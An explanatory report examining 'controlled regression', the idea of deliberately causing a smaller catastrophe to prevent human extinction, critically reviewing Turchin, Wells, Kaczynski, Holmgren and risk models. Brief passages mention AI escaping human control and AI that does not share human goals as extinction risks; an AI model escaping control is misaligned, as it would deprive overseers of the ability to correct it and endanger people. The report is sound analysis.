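# Deliberately causing a small catastrophe to prevent a larger one

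## What is proposed, and where the idea comes from

Researchers who study catastrophic risk ask how humanity could suffer a worldwide disaster, how likely that is, and how people could prevent or survive it. A few writers in and around the field have suggested that a limited disaster might spare humanity a far worse one by destroying dangerous technology or frightening people into caution. This suggestion easily leads to the idea that somebody should cause the limited disaster deliberately. Almost everyone who studies these risks rejects this idea, including Alexey Turchin, a writer on human extinction and life extension, who named such plans "controlled regression".

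The idea resembles some accepted practices. Foresters burn undergrowth to leave less fuel for a later wildfire, and surgeons amputate a limb to save a patient. But a forester has seen many fires, burns inside a prepared line, and is accountable if the fire escapes. It is much less clear that anyone has similar experience, control and accountability when acting on civilization as a whole.

### Catastrophe, extinction and collapse

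A *global catastrophe* is a disaster that does serious damage to human well-being across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be one. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. An asteroid impact that killed everyone is a clear example. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) points out in *Extinction of the human species* that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the varied environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children.

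Many writers set extinction apart from every other disaster because it also prevents all later generations from existing. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) calculate that if 10 billion people would otherwise have lived at any one time for the next 1.6 million years, extinction would take away about 1.6 × 10^16 years of life. A disaster that killed four billion people with forty years left to each of them would take away 1.6 × 10^11 years, a hundred-thousandth as much. If future lives are counted in this way, causing a smaller catastrophe to prevent extinction might seem worthwhile, even if the smaller catastrophe killed billions of people.

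*Collapse* means a lasting loss of large-scale government, trade and industry that leaves survivors. The end of the western Roman Empire is the familiar regional example, but no collapse has yet been worldwide. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson defines social collapse more narrowly, as a fall in productivity out of proportion to the disruption that caused it. Societies depend on many kinds of capital that people have gradually adapted to one another, and a large enough shock leaves that capital mismatched. In *The Next Apocalypse*, the archaeologist Chris Begley argues that the Maya and Roman breakdowns were long processes of change more than sudden destruction. If he is right, there are few historical precedents for a collapse that someone starts on a chosen day.

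A collapse counts as a global catastrophe rather than an existential one only if the survivors eventually rebuild. Every proposal to use collapse as a protection against extinction is therefore a gamble that they would.

### Turchin's map

The phrase "controlled regression" comes from Turchin's one-page chart *All Possible Ways to Prevent Human Extinction Risks* (2014), which he revised until 2017. The chart sorts ideas into Plan A (prevent the catastrophe), Plan B (survive it), Plan C (preserve information about humanity in case nobody survives), Plan D (improbable ideas), and a group he labels bad plans. Turchin wanted the chart to be complete, and in *Roadmap* (2015) he offered readers of the forum LessWrong fifty dollars for any method of prevention he had missed. An entry on the chart is therefore good evidence that somebody had the idea, but no evidence that Turchin or anyone else favored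 it.

Under "controlled regression" Turchin lists five things. The first is the use of a small catastrophe to prevent a large one, which he credits in brackets to Willard Wells, an American physicist. Another is Luddism, or the giving up of dangerous science, which he credits to Theodore Kaczynski, the bomber who wrote *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The rest are an ecological civilization without technology, limits on personal and collective intelligence, and a retreat from globalization into a world of many separate powers, which he notes may make wars more likely. The five share a direction but little else, and only the first requires a disaster. A country could abandon a line of research, for example, by an ordinary vote.

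Another block on Turchin's chart, "Small catastrophe for unification", contains the idea that a lesser disaster could bring humanity together by changing how people see the world. In this case the disaster would change politics without destroying the technology. In this report, the *setback argument* is the claim that a disaster would prevent a worse one by destroying or delaying dangerous technology. The *warning argument* is the claim that it would do so by frightening people into taking precautions.

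People easily confuse the warning argument with the setback argument. In the 2015 discussion, one contributor suggested classifying a failed amateur biology project as "controlled regression", which is a kind of setback, because small nuclear disasters had discouraged later risk-taking. Discouraging risk-taking is the effect of a warning. The two arguments call for different disasters. A warning has to leave governments, laboratories and news services working so that someone can take precautions, whereas a lasting setback has to wreck many of those institutions. An event large enough to delay a technology for generations could leave nobody able to act on the lesson, while one mild enough to serve as a lesson might delay the technology very little. Anyone who uses both arguments at once needs to describe one event that could do both.

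A third idea on the chart is depopulation. Turchin's stated rationale is that fewer people would use fewer resources and be easier to control, but he puts it among the bad plans. In a later analysis, he traces the largest risks to dangerous technologies in the hands of dangerous actors. This is a further weakness in the plan, because a smaller population could still contain both.

Turchin rejected the whole class in *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), the paper in which he explained the chart. He defines bad plans as those with "a priori negative utility", meaning that one can tell in advance that they would do more harm than good, because they would cause a catastrophe instead of preventing one. His examples are depopulation, Luddism and deliberate small catastrophes to stop progress, and a table in the paper adds "controllable regression". He had already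 told the forum in 2015 that lowering human intelligence, one of the entries under controlled regression, belonged with the bad plans.

The verdict is probably right, but the definition does not establish it. A defender of controlled regression would say that the plan results in one catastrophe but also prevents another, and Turchin's wording does not allow for that possibility. He also states flatly that bad plans raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe, but he does not estimate the harm they do, although he gives rough estimates of success for Plans A, B and C. His list of bad plans does not include causing a small catastrophe to unite people. He does discuss a world government that emerges from a world war, which he calls the least appealing of the solutions he surveys and says he is not advocating. He does not assess a smaller shock that unites people without conquest.

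### What Wells said

Turchin credits Wells without giving a title or page, but Wells spoke on the subject in October 2009 at the University of California, San Diego. His talk was about his new book, *Apocalypse When?*, which uses statistical methods to estimate how long humanity will last. Popescu (2009), a campus news report also titled *Apocalypse When?*, quotes his conclusion: "The survival of our species depends on having some cataclysm that wipes out civilization." He told the audience that such an event might be doomsday for four billion people but would probably rescue the species, because it would also destroy the means by which humans could destroy themselves. Four billion was more than half of the people then alive, and this is the scale of the "small" catastrophe that Turchin's entry attributes to Wells.

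In Popescu's report, Wells predicts what a cataclysm would do but does not call for anyone to start one. The last chapter of the book, *Apocalypse how?* (2010), also makes a forecast. Its abstract opens by putting the chance of long-term survival at roughly 70 percent, which Wells finds encouraging. His gloomy remark is consistent with that estimate if he expected a cataclysm to happen without anyone deliberately causing it.

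Wells came closest to a recommendation in *The Case for Survival Colonies*, a later essay for the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival. He writes that one of the surest ways to prevent extinction is "to let the collapse of civilization happen", after which people would rebuild, wiser for the experience. He is describing allowing a collapse rather than causing one. He then asks how to rescue civilization without endangering the species, and spends the rest of the essay on his answer, which is to set up survival colonies of at least a hundred people with the skills to start again. His later book, *Prospects for Human Survival*, proposes a similar remedy and a second one. A critic on Beliefnet reports that Wells wants rich, technically well-equipped "preppers" to save themselves so that they can rebuild civilization after a calamity. *Book Review* (2016),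 whose author sits on the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board, describes the other remedy, a "Nanny AI" that its makers would program to love and serve humanity.

Wells does not propose in any of these places that anyone cause a disaster. Turchin may have had some other passage in mind, but his chart lists what looks like a forecast as a plan. Where he returns to deliberate catastrophes in the 2018 paper, he cites Kaczynski and an essay by Hanson about Kaczynski, and does not mention Wells.

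### Causing, allowing, hoping, threatening, predicting

The slide from forecast to plan is common enough in this subject that the possible attitudes to a useful disaster need separating.

A *prediction* that a disaster would help is a claim about cause and effect, and its truth doesn't depend on what anyone wants. A seismologist may be right that a moderate earthquake would lead a city to enforce its building code. That doesn't make it permissible to cause an earthquake. It doesn't even show that the earthquake would be good on balance, because the prediction leaves out the people it would kill or injure.

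Hoping for the disaster, or welcoming it when it arrives, adds a judgment that the benefit outweighs the harm, but it doesn't add an act. Turchin's examples of a catastrophe that might unite humanity were a pandemic, a small asteroid and a local nuclear war, and an asteroid could strike without anyone causing it. The contributor he was answering, who was discussing the same line on the same chart, then explained that he had meant catastrophes that people create in order to bring the change about. The central moral question is whether people cause the disaster deliberately, and the two men had been making different assumptions about that.

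People can *allow* a disaster only if they have the power to stop it. A government that could contain an outbreak and decides not to has allowed it, but a physicist who only expects civilization to fall has not allowed the fall. This makes Wells's "let" hard to classify. It expresses little more than resignation if its readers could not prevent a collapse anyway. As advice to people who could prevent one, it would be a grave proposal, much closer to causing the collapse than the word "let" suggests.

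Someone who *threatens* harm usually hopes never to carry it out. Turchin's chart also has an entry for this, "Doomsday blackmail". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report on how governments might handle advanced artificial intelligence, describes a more sober version in its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario, in which countries slow one another's AI development through sabotage and deterrence. The report concludes that this course appears to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophic harm, as does every other course it considers except an enforceable international halt. Unlike a deliberate catastrophe, a threat can succeed without any damage being done. But it has to be believed, and someone who prepares to carry it out needs much the same justification as someone who intends to cause the harm.

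The proposal here is to *cause* the disaster. This is the only one of the five attitudes that requires someone to choose the event, its size and its victims, so it needs the most support.

### The argument in five premises

Neither Turchin's one-line entry nor Wells's remarks amount to a complete argument for the deliberate act. Anyone who wanted to make one would need at least the following:

1. A larger catastrophe is likely.
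2. A smaller catastrophe would make it less likely.
3. The smaller catastrophe would stay small.
4. No less harmful means would do.
5. Someone could know all this and be permitted to act on it.

Most of the writing that seems sympathetic to the idea supports only the first premise, that a larger catastrophe is likely. The benefit of a smaller catastrophe is the reduction in that likelihood, and a person could be certain that disaster is coming without having any reason to think a smaller one would avert it. The second premise, that the smaller catastrophe would make the larger one less likely, can be read in two ways. In the setback argument, it is a claim about how long lost technology stays lost and what happens when it returns. In the warning argument, it is a claim about how people and governments behave when frightened, and evidence for one claim does little to support the other.

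"Small" in the third premise must mean small relative to the catastrophe that the act would prevent, since Wells's case involves four billion deaths. The premise rules out a disaster that itself becomes an existential catastrophe, either by killing everyone or by leaving survivors who never recover. Under the fourth premise, even a small catastrophe that worked would be unjustified if a treaty, better monitoring or a set of refuges would have worked as well. Turchin's chart lists many possible alternatives of this kind.

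The argument fails if any one of these four factual claims is false. Someone who thinks each claim is 80% likely to be true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all four are true at about 40%. The smaller disaster would cause harm whether or not the claims are true.

The fifth premise combines two conditions, and either can fail without the other. A person might be right about all four facts by luck, without evidence that would justify risking other people's lives. Even with excellent evidence, it might be wrong for that person to kill people who never agreed to die so that others could survive.

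## The premise that continued progress leads to extinction

Those who think that civilization must fall for humanity to survive usually reason as follows. Scientists keep finding new ways people could kill everyone, and falling prices put these within reach of more people. Governments compete and cannot agree to stop. Eventually somebody will use one of these technologies, or lose control of it, and leave no survivors. A collapse that came first would kill enormous numbers of people, but some would live. Other writers argue similarly that civilization must fall to protect the living world from climate change.

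Extinction can be very unlikely in any given year but likely eventually. A disaster with a 1% chance of striking each year, for example, has a 63% chance of striking within a century. The argument still requires evidence that the annual chance is high or rising, and that people will fail to bring it down.

### Estimating survival from past survival

Wells thought the future was too unpredictable for the usual method of listing hazards and simulating them. Instead, he looked at how long other things with no fixed lifespan tend to last. According to Popescu, Wells chose business firms and stage shows because, like humanity, they can replace their members and carry on.

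For example, a tourist walks into a theater knowing only that the show has already run for 100 nights. If she is equally likely to have arrived at any point in the run, there is an even chance that she has come in the first half and that at least 100 nights remain. More generally, if the show has run for P nights, the chance that it will run for at least F more is P / (P + F), so the chance of at least 300 more nights is one in four. According to his publisher, Wells derived his own survival formula in four ways, one of which relies on an observer's random arrival, as in this example. The others use the records of firms and shows, uncertainty about the rate of risk, and Bayesian theory, the mathematics of revising probabilities in light of evidence.

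To apply the method to humanity, Wells separated natural hazards from man-made ones. Humans have lived with natural hazards throughout their history, but he thought the world changed around 1950, and that genetic engineering, robots and other technologies would soon make self-extinction feasible. He measured exposure to danger in "people-centuries", by analogy with man-hours, which makes sense if people are the source of the danger. A century with eight billion people counts twice as much as one with four billion. Wells calculated that humanity has a half-life of 8.6 billion people-centuries, or about one century at today's population.

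That half-life appears to conflict with his 70% chance of long-term survival, since a constant half-life of one century would leave only a 3% chance of surviving five centuries. The near-extinction event that Wells expected reconciles the two figures. It would destroy dangerous technology and also lower the risk per century, because 80 million survivors would take a hundred times as long as eight billion people to accumulate the same number of people-centuries. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, report that Wells thought smaller catastrophes two to three times as likely as larger ones. His 70% is equivalent to odds of 7 to 3, within that range, so it is probably just the chance that the survivable disaster comes first.

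The choice of comparison is the weakest part of the method. Jake Whitehill, a graduate student who heard the talk, objected that Wells could have picked many other data sets that would have contradicted him. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, whose work ÓhÉigeartaigh reviews in *Extinction of the human species*, started from the survival record of the genus *Homo* and estimated the risk of extinction from natural causes at less than one in 870,000 a year, which corresponds to a half-life of more than 600,000 years. Their figure leaves out man-made dangers, so it does not refute Wells. But it shows how much an estimate depends on the record a statistician starts from, and nobody has a long record for the dangers that worried Wells most.

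Wells defends his formula as the best available prediction for anyone who doesn't know the law that governs a process. That is reasonable for the tourist in the theater, but if she has read that the lead actor is leaving next week, she should use that information. Likewise, people know a good deal about nuclear arsenals and infectious disease, and estimates of extinction risk should take it into account. Statisticians can count the firms that closed and the shows that flopped, but nobody has a list of technological species that died out, and anyone who calculates humanity's odds belongs to a species that has survived so far. Even the reassuring figure for natural risk may be misleading. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, points out that it ignores how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems modern societies depend on.

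Wells's statistics on how long shows run don't support his separate claim that a cataclysm would save the species, which depends on what disasters do to technology. A 70% chance of survival doesn't require a cataclysm either. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed the hazards case by case and arrived at the same figure for the next five centuries, according to *Apocalypse sooner or later*, a review of his book in Times Higher Education. Leslie called the figure only something he felt inclined to say, and the reviewer complained that he had not combined the separate risks mathematically.

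### Kaczynski's case for an early breakdown

Theodore Kaczynski murdered three people and injured 23 others with bombs he mailed or delivered himself. He mainly targeted scientists, according to the German broadcaster DW's report on his death in prison. His arguments still need an answer because some readers find them convincing. In *The Unabomber's Ethics* (2018), the philosopher Ole Martin Moen urges other philosophers to reconstruct the positions of dangerous ideologues, separate the factual premises from the moral ones, and show exactly where they go wrong.

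In *Industrial Society and Its Future*, Kaczynski argues that the bigger the industrial system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be, so if it is going to break down "it had best break down sooner rather than later." He admits a sudden breakdown would kill many people, because the world's population can't feed itself without advanced technology. But he thinks revolutionaries could succeed only if the system was already in enough trouble to have a good chance of failing by itself. He concludes that they might reduce the harm by hastening the breakdown.

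The argument depends heavily on how likely the later breakdown is, and the claim that larger systems fail worse does not by itself show that failure is likely. Suppose that a breakdown in fifty years would kill twice as many people as one today. Causing one today would then save lives on average only if the later breakdown was more than 50% likely and the early one prevented it. This calculation also leaves out the fifty years of ordinary life that people would lose.

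That claim is also only partly true. The astronomer Martin Rees has pointed out that a catastrophe that cut off power and food would quickly make cities uninhabitable, and a more urban world exposes more people to that danger. But the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that in the long run growth is likely to make society richer and able to spend more on its own safety.

In his manifesto, Kaczynski wanted the industrial system gone mainly for the sake of freedom and dignity, not human survival. He writes that many people value freedom and dignity more than a long life. His theory that the system must end in extinction came later, in *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself* (2011) and then in a book, *Anti-Tech Revolution*. The theory concerns what he calls self-propagating systems, which tend to promote their own survival and propagation. Bacteria, companies and states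 would all count.

Kaczynski reasons that competition among such systems rewards whatever brings an advantage now. A company or state that spends resources on preparing for a distant breakdown will lose ground to rivals that don't. Competition also favors groups that operate over the largest area that transport and communication allow, which today is the whole planet. This leaves a few worldwide powers that depend on stable conditions, have no incentive to protect them, and are so closely connected that a failure in one place spreads everywhere. He expects their struggle to push conditions so far outside previous limits that complex life, including humans, will have almost no chance of surviving. This would also explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. On this view, even a large nuclear war now would be better than waiting, because some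 people would survive it.

Robin Hanson replied in *Kaczynski's Collapse Theory* (2018), on his blog Overcoming Bias, that most large competing organizations spend a lot on preparing for rare disasters, which the theory implies they can't afford to do. The world economy has been interconnected for centuries and has never shrunk by half in that time. A total collapse would take at least thirty successive halvings. (Thirty halvings of today's population would leave about eight people.) Hanson also thinks the theory should be easy to test on small complex systems of competitors, and he knows of no test that supports it.

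Hanson's economic evidence counts against the claim that collapse is inevitable. It is weaker evidence that extinction is unlikely, because the centuries he refers to include only about eighty years with nuclear weapons, and an engineered disease could kill people directly without a long economic decline first. But Kaczynski needs near certainty that continued progress leads to extinction, since he would accept the deaths of most people alive to avoid it. Hanson points out that even someone who believed the theory would do better to divide the world into a dozen mostly isolated regions, which would remove the worldwide connections the theory blames without destroying civilization.

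Hanson does credit Kaczynski with recognizing how little anyone can steer history, because people struggle to coordinate on a large scale and to foresee the distant effects of their choices. But this insight counts against Kaczynski's own plan, because only the distant effects of a deliberate collapse could justify it.

### The ecological version

In the ecological version of the argument, the danger is the damage industrial society does to the climate and other living things. David Holmgren made this case in his December 2013 essay *Crash on Demand*. Holmgren is an Australian who co-founded permaculture, a method of designing farms and gardens modeled on natural ecosystems.

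Holmgren had expected oil production to fall fast enough to shrink the world economy and its greenhouse gas emissions. He conceded in the essay that this had not happened. Energy companies had instead responded to high prices by turning to tar sands, shale gas and other sources that produce more emissions than conventional oil. Because governments had failed to agree on limits, he looked to a financial crash to curb emissions. If credit became scarce, companies would struggle to pay for new extraction projects, and frightened consumers would buy only essentials. He put the chance of a global economic collapse severe enough to stop emissions growing at 50% or more within five years.

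Holmgren then asks whether activists could bring the crash about. He calculates that if 10% of people in affluent countries halved their consumption and moved half their assets out of the financial system and into their households and communities, demand and the savings available for banks to lend would each fall by 5%. He believes that a system dependent on debt and constant growth might not withstand this. The methods are legal and peaceful, and many people already practice them for their own sake. The proposal is an example of deliberate catastrophe because of its intended result, which Holmgren describes as "crisis now, rather than later".

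Rob Hopkins, who started the Transition movement to make local communities more self-reliant, calls Holmgren one of his heroes but rejects the plan in *Holmgren's 'Crash on Demand'* (2014). He finds no research behind the claim that a boycott by a tenth of the population would bring down the economy. Emissions were growing fastest in countries such as China and India, which have few of the disillusioned middle-class consumers that the plan requires. He also disputes the assumption that an economy must either grow or collapse, and quotes economists such as Peter Victor, who is trying to work out how an economy could do neither. His strongest objection is that better-off people would be choosing a crash for people in poor city districts who rely on welfare payments and have no land to grow food on.

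Nicole Foss, a writer on finance and energy whose forecasts had influenced Holmgren, agreed with him that a crash was coming, but her reply for The Automatic Earth (2014) argues that this is a reason not to cause one. She thinks the financial system would fail without help, and activists who had announced that they wanted it to fail would take the blame. She accepts weakening the system as a side effect of preparing for trouble, but objects to making its failure the goal. She also questions Holmgren's arithmetic, arguing that a 5% fall in savings need not mean a 5% fall in lending, because banks create money when they lend, and that nobody can calculate in advance how a financial system will respond to such a shock.

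The five years passed without the collapse that Holmgren thought at least as likely as not. A single failed forecast at those odds is only weak evidence against his reasoning. But Foss had been equally sure that a crash was coming, which suggests that a small circle of writers can easily reinforce one another's confidence. Holmgren himself saw that his plan would be hard to judge even if a crash followed. *David Holmgren's "Crash on Demand"* (Resilience) quotes his remark that "no one could ever say" whether the boycott had triggered the crash.

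Deep Green Resistance, a radical environmental movement, wants to bring down industrial civilization for the sake of the living planet. Foss describes its approach as more openly destructive than Holmgren's. Its members give great weight to the survival of other species in its own right, so someone who shares their values could accept the conclusion while rejecting the premise that humanity is heading for extinction.

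The ecological version is weak as an argument about human survival. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two philosophers who take extinction very seriously, both conclude that climate change is very unlikely to cause it directly. Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have neglected the worst cases, and that warming could make other threats worse. Kareiva and Carranza, who surveyed the literature on biodiversity, report growing doubt that its loss threatens human existence. Climate change could still cause immense suffering without threatening the species. That would be a strong reason to cut emissions, but a much weaker reason to adopt a plan that accepts immense suffering to avoid something worse.

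### More people with more dangerous tools

The most explicit model of rising danger comes from Justin Shovelain and Alexey Turchin. Their 2018 paper is an unfinished draft. In it the two writers leave queries to each other in the text, including one that asks whether a formula should contain a sum or a product. The basic idea is sound, however, and it is easy to state. If each of n groups has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in any year, and all act independently, then the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years is

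P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)

(1 − p) is the chance that one group gets through one year without causing a catastrophe, and the formula includes this factor once for each group in each year. If 100 groups each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 10% within a century and would reach 95% after about 3,000 years.

Shovelain and Turchin then suppose that the number of groups doubles every two years as equipment gets cheaper. Starting from a single group with the same one in 100,000 chance, they calculate that the accumulated risk is about 1% after ten years and 99% after twenty. They conclude that nearly all the danger would fall within one "dangerous decade", which might begin as early as the 2020s. Making each group ten times as dangerous would bring that decade forward by only about five years, so they claim that the result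 hardly depends on the starting assumptions.

The arithmetic contains several mistakes. The draft calculates the number of groups as e^(0.5T), which doubles every 1.4 years instead of every two. This gives about 22,000 groups after twenty years, whereas doubling every two years gives 1,024. The graph also multiplies the latest number of groups by all the years that have passed, as if every group had existed from the start. Correcting both errors lowers the accumulated risk after twenty years from 99% to about 3%. The corrected risk reaches about 61% after thirty years and passes 99% after thirty-five. A table also overstates the risk in the comparison case, where the number of groups stays constant, giving 95% at a point where the formula gives 9.5%.

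The corrected model still produces a rapid rise from about 1% to 99%, over roughly eighteen years instead of ten. But these results show that the model is very sensitive to how fast the number of groups grows. It also assumes that this growth never slows, that each group stays as dangerous as before, and that nobody improves defenses or restricts access. In an extended version, the technology also becomes more dangerous, and the probability that a single group will cause a catastrophe in a given year rises above 100% after about three years, which is impossible. One of the writers asks whether the formula ought to prevent this.

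Shovelain and Turchin also suggest that the danger may be self-limiting, because smaller catastrophes could halt technological progress before larger ones become possible. They define a smaller catastrophe as one that stops progress for a considerable time without causing extinction, whether or not civilization can rebuild. But if the number of dangerous groups grew very quickly, many smaller catastrophes might strike at once and add up to a global one.

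They present the early arrival of smaller catastrophes as a result of the model, but the formula has no term for size, so it can't show that small catastrophes come before large ones. For that they rely on Wells's estimate, and their section on the point is only three short paragraphs long. They propose a worldwide system to license and monitor dangerous technology, and discuss how states or an advanced AI might run it. If the danger does grow with the number of people who have access to the technology, restricting access deals with the cause directly. They don't recommend causing a small catastrophe.

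### How far the estimates differ

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six. A 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risk produced a similar figure, a 19% chance of extinction before 2100. By contrast, the natural risk estimated from the record of *Homo* is less than one in 8,000 per century. Nearly all of Ord's one in six therefore comes from things that people do or might do, and the evidence is weakest for those risks.

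Ord considers artificial intelligence the largest risk, with a one in ten chance of catastrophe from AI that does not share human goals. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers published in 2024, between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, while Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider it extremely unlikely that a biological weapon would kill everyone, though they do not rule it out. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that Ord's estimates for both pandemics and climate change are too high. Even for a single particle collider, where the physics is comparatively well understood, published estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differed by a factor of 500.

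These disagreements are hard to settle because most of the events in question have never happened. Ord says his numbers indicate only the right order of magnitude, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks they contain some guesswork. A similar result from another group of experts is limited evidence that the numbers are right, since those experts also gave subjective judgments and may have read the same books and worried about the same technologies.

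Ord's estimate of a one in six risk is high enough to justify a great deal of effort to reduce it, but it also implies a five in six chance that humanity gets through the century without a deliberate collapse. Kaczynski's near-certainty of extinction is far above Ord's estimate. About four-fifths of Ord's total comes from AI and engineered pandemics, so a person who accepts his figures has a reason to make those two technologies safer or to slow them down. To justify destroying the rest of civilization as well, that person would need a further argument that no narrower measure could work.

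## Whether a setback removes the danger or postpones it

Suppose a disaster delays a dangerous technology by two hundred years. Humanity is safer only if something about the danger has changed by the time the technology arrives. That depends on the kind of danger and on what the survivors do in the meantime.

### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in his book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* accumulates for as long as humanity stays in a given condition. *State vs. step risk*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. A *transition risk* comes from going through a change, such as the arrival of a new technology, and waiting longer does not increase it. Bostrom called this "step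 risk", and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* credits the more common name, "transition risk", to Toby Ord. If the first highly capable AI has a one in ten chance of escaping human control, building the same system fifty years later with no better understanding of it carries the same chance.

Some technologies bring both transition risk and state risk. The invention of nuclear weapons was a transition, but the arsenals have been a state risk ever since, one that rises and falls with tensions between the countries that own them.

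A setback interrupts a state risk without ending it. For example, humanity might need a hundred years of living with large arsenals before it learns to do without them. If a disaster destroys industry in the eightieth year, and the survivors' descendants rebuild the arsenals and need a hundred years of their own, humanity will have spent 180 years in danger instead of 100. The survivors would also still face any transition risk that lay ahead before the setback, and would have to repeat the transitions that people today have already come through. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might be much lower at first, but people would then face nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialization and the hazards of biotechnology again.

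Delay can still be valuable if people use it to prepare. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI, which accumulate the longer that world lasts, to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. On that view, waiting adds little risk, and a defender of the setback argument might say that a disaster gives people a great deal of time.

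The value of the time gained from a setback depends on what people do with it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching a superhuman AI to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient may want to wait for a more skillful surgeon, but the disease could kill him first, and he gains nothing by waiting if surgery is not improving. Bostrom considers only the interests of people now alive, so he counts their ordinary deaths as a harm of delay. Someone concerned mainly with future generations would give those deaths much less weight. Bostrom also describes a simpler model, published by Binder in 2021, that avoids this complication. It says the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from other dangers. If that hazard is 0.1% and the chance of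 a safe launch is currently 80%, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 0.08 percentage points.

In two models of a pause in AI development, the pause is useful because safety research continues during it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models an agreed pause, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise have been. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) likewise ties the value of each month of a pause to the share of effort that goes into safety during it. The size of these effects is speculative. A collapse, unlike a pause, would stop the research, and some of the earlier results might be lost.

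### The break-even condition

Algebra shows how much safer the second attempt would have to be. Let q be the chance that humanity's first attempt to get through a period of dangerous technology ends in existential catastrophe. Without a setback, humanity avoids that catastrophe with probability 1 − q.

With a setback, four things have to go right. The intended small disaster must not become an existential catastrophe itself, and if the chance that it does is e, this step succeeds with probability 1 − e. The survivors must then recover, with probability R, and avoid extinction in the interval before dangerous technology returns, with probability s. Finally, they must come through the second passage, which has its own risk, q2. Each of these probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so the chance that all four succeed is their product. The setback improves humanity's chances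 only if

(1 − e) · R · s · (1 − q2) > 1 − q

None of the first three factors can be greater than 1, so if the second passage is as dangerous as the first, the left side cannot exceed the right. The setback then makes survival less likely or at best leaves it unchanged. Even if q is 99%, a setback can improve the chance of survival only if q2 is lower than q.

As an illustration, let q be 0.2, slightly more pessimistic than Ord's one in six. Suppose the disaster has only a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the survivors have a 90% chance of recovering, and their descendants have a 98% chance of getting through the interval. The probability of reaching the second passage is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.98, or about 0.873. To match the 0.8 chance of survival without a setback, the chance of surviving that passage must be at least 0.8 / 0.873, or about 0.916. So q2 must be below about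 0.084, which is less than half the danger assumed for people today.

With the same values for the disaster, the recovery and the interval, the setback carries a 12.7% chance of ruining humanity's future before the second passage begins. If q is below about 12.7%, even a perfectly safe second passage cannot justify the setback. If q is one in six, as Ord estimates, the setback can be justified only if q2 is below about 4.6%, roughly a quarter of the original risk.

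The result is very sensitive to R, the chance of recovery. If q is 0.2 and R rises to 0.95, the second passage can carry a risk of up to 13%. If R falls to 0.85, that limit drops to 3%, and below about 0.825 the setback fails even if the second passage carries no risk. Few people could estimate the chance of rebuilding civilization to within five percentage points.

The condition also gives no weight to the people the disaster would kill, because it compares only the chances that humanity's long-term future survives. With q2 at 0.083, for instance, a setback on the scale that Wells had in mind would kill four billion people and still pass the test, because it would raise the chance of survival from 80% to about 80.07%.

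One reply is that the survivors need not recover at all. Under the condition, a permanent loss of technology counts as a failure because it would be a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Kaczynski, who wanted industry gone for good, would have called it a success. Suppose recovery is only 50% likely and q2 is the same as q, at 0.2. If permanent life without industry counts as a good outcome, the chance of a good outcome is about 88% with the setback and 80% without it.

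So part of the disagreement is about values, and no estimate of q will settle it. But a person who takes this position can no longer claim that a small disaster would protect civilization, and their argument works only if technology never returns. People without science would also remain exposed to asteroids, eruptions and disease indefinitely.

### Would survivors rebuild?

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany. They would have crops and livestock that took early farmers thousands of years to breed, metal already smelted in the ruins, and at least some of the world's books. Knowing that electricity and vaccines are possible would also help them reinvent both. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that survivors would probably rebuild even after a very severe collapse.

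People in several parts of the world developed farming independently, which suggests that survivors who lost it would eventually develop it again. The historical evidence that they would industrialize again is weaker. The industrial revolution began only once, in a country with plenty of coal near the surface, and nobody knows how much luck was involved.

Much of that coal is now gone. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to restarting civilization after a collapse, has argued that an industrial revolution without fossil fuels would be very difficult, though perhaps not impossible. Survivors could make charcoal from wood and draw power from wind and water, but growing the wood takes land that they would also need for food. MacAskill counts this difficulty as a reason to leave the remaining coal in the ground. Oil would be even harder to recover than coal, because much of what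 is left lies under the sea or in rock that only advanced equipment can reach.

Shovelain and Turchin mention "W-risks", the futurist Nell Watson's name for catastrophes after which civilization may be unable to restart because easily accessible resources have run out. That possibility is one of the main reasons to put R well below 1.

A longer interval could also both help and hinder recovery. After ten thousand years the forests would have regrown and most of the excess carbon dioxide would have left the atmosphere, so the next industrial society might begin with a cleaner planet, but the books would have rotted. Natural hazards alone would add little risk over such periods. If the chance of natural extinction is one in 870,000 a year, the upper limit estimated from the record of *Homo*, the cumulative risk would take about 17,500 years to reach the 2% assumed for the interval in the example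 above. Most of that 2% therefore comes from other risks, such as surviving weapons, a damaged climate, and the fragility of a small and scattered population.

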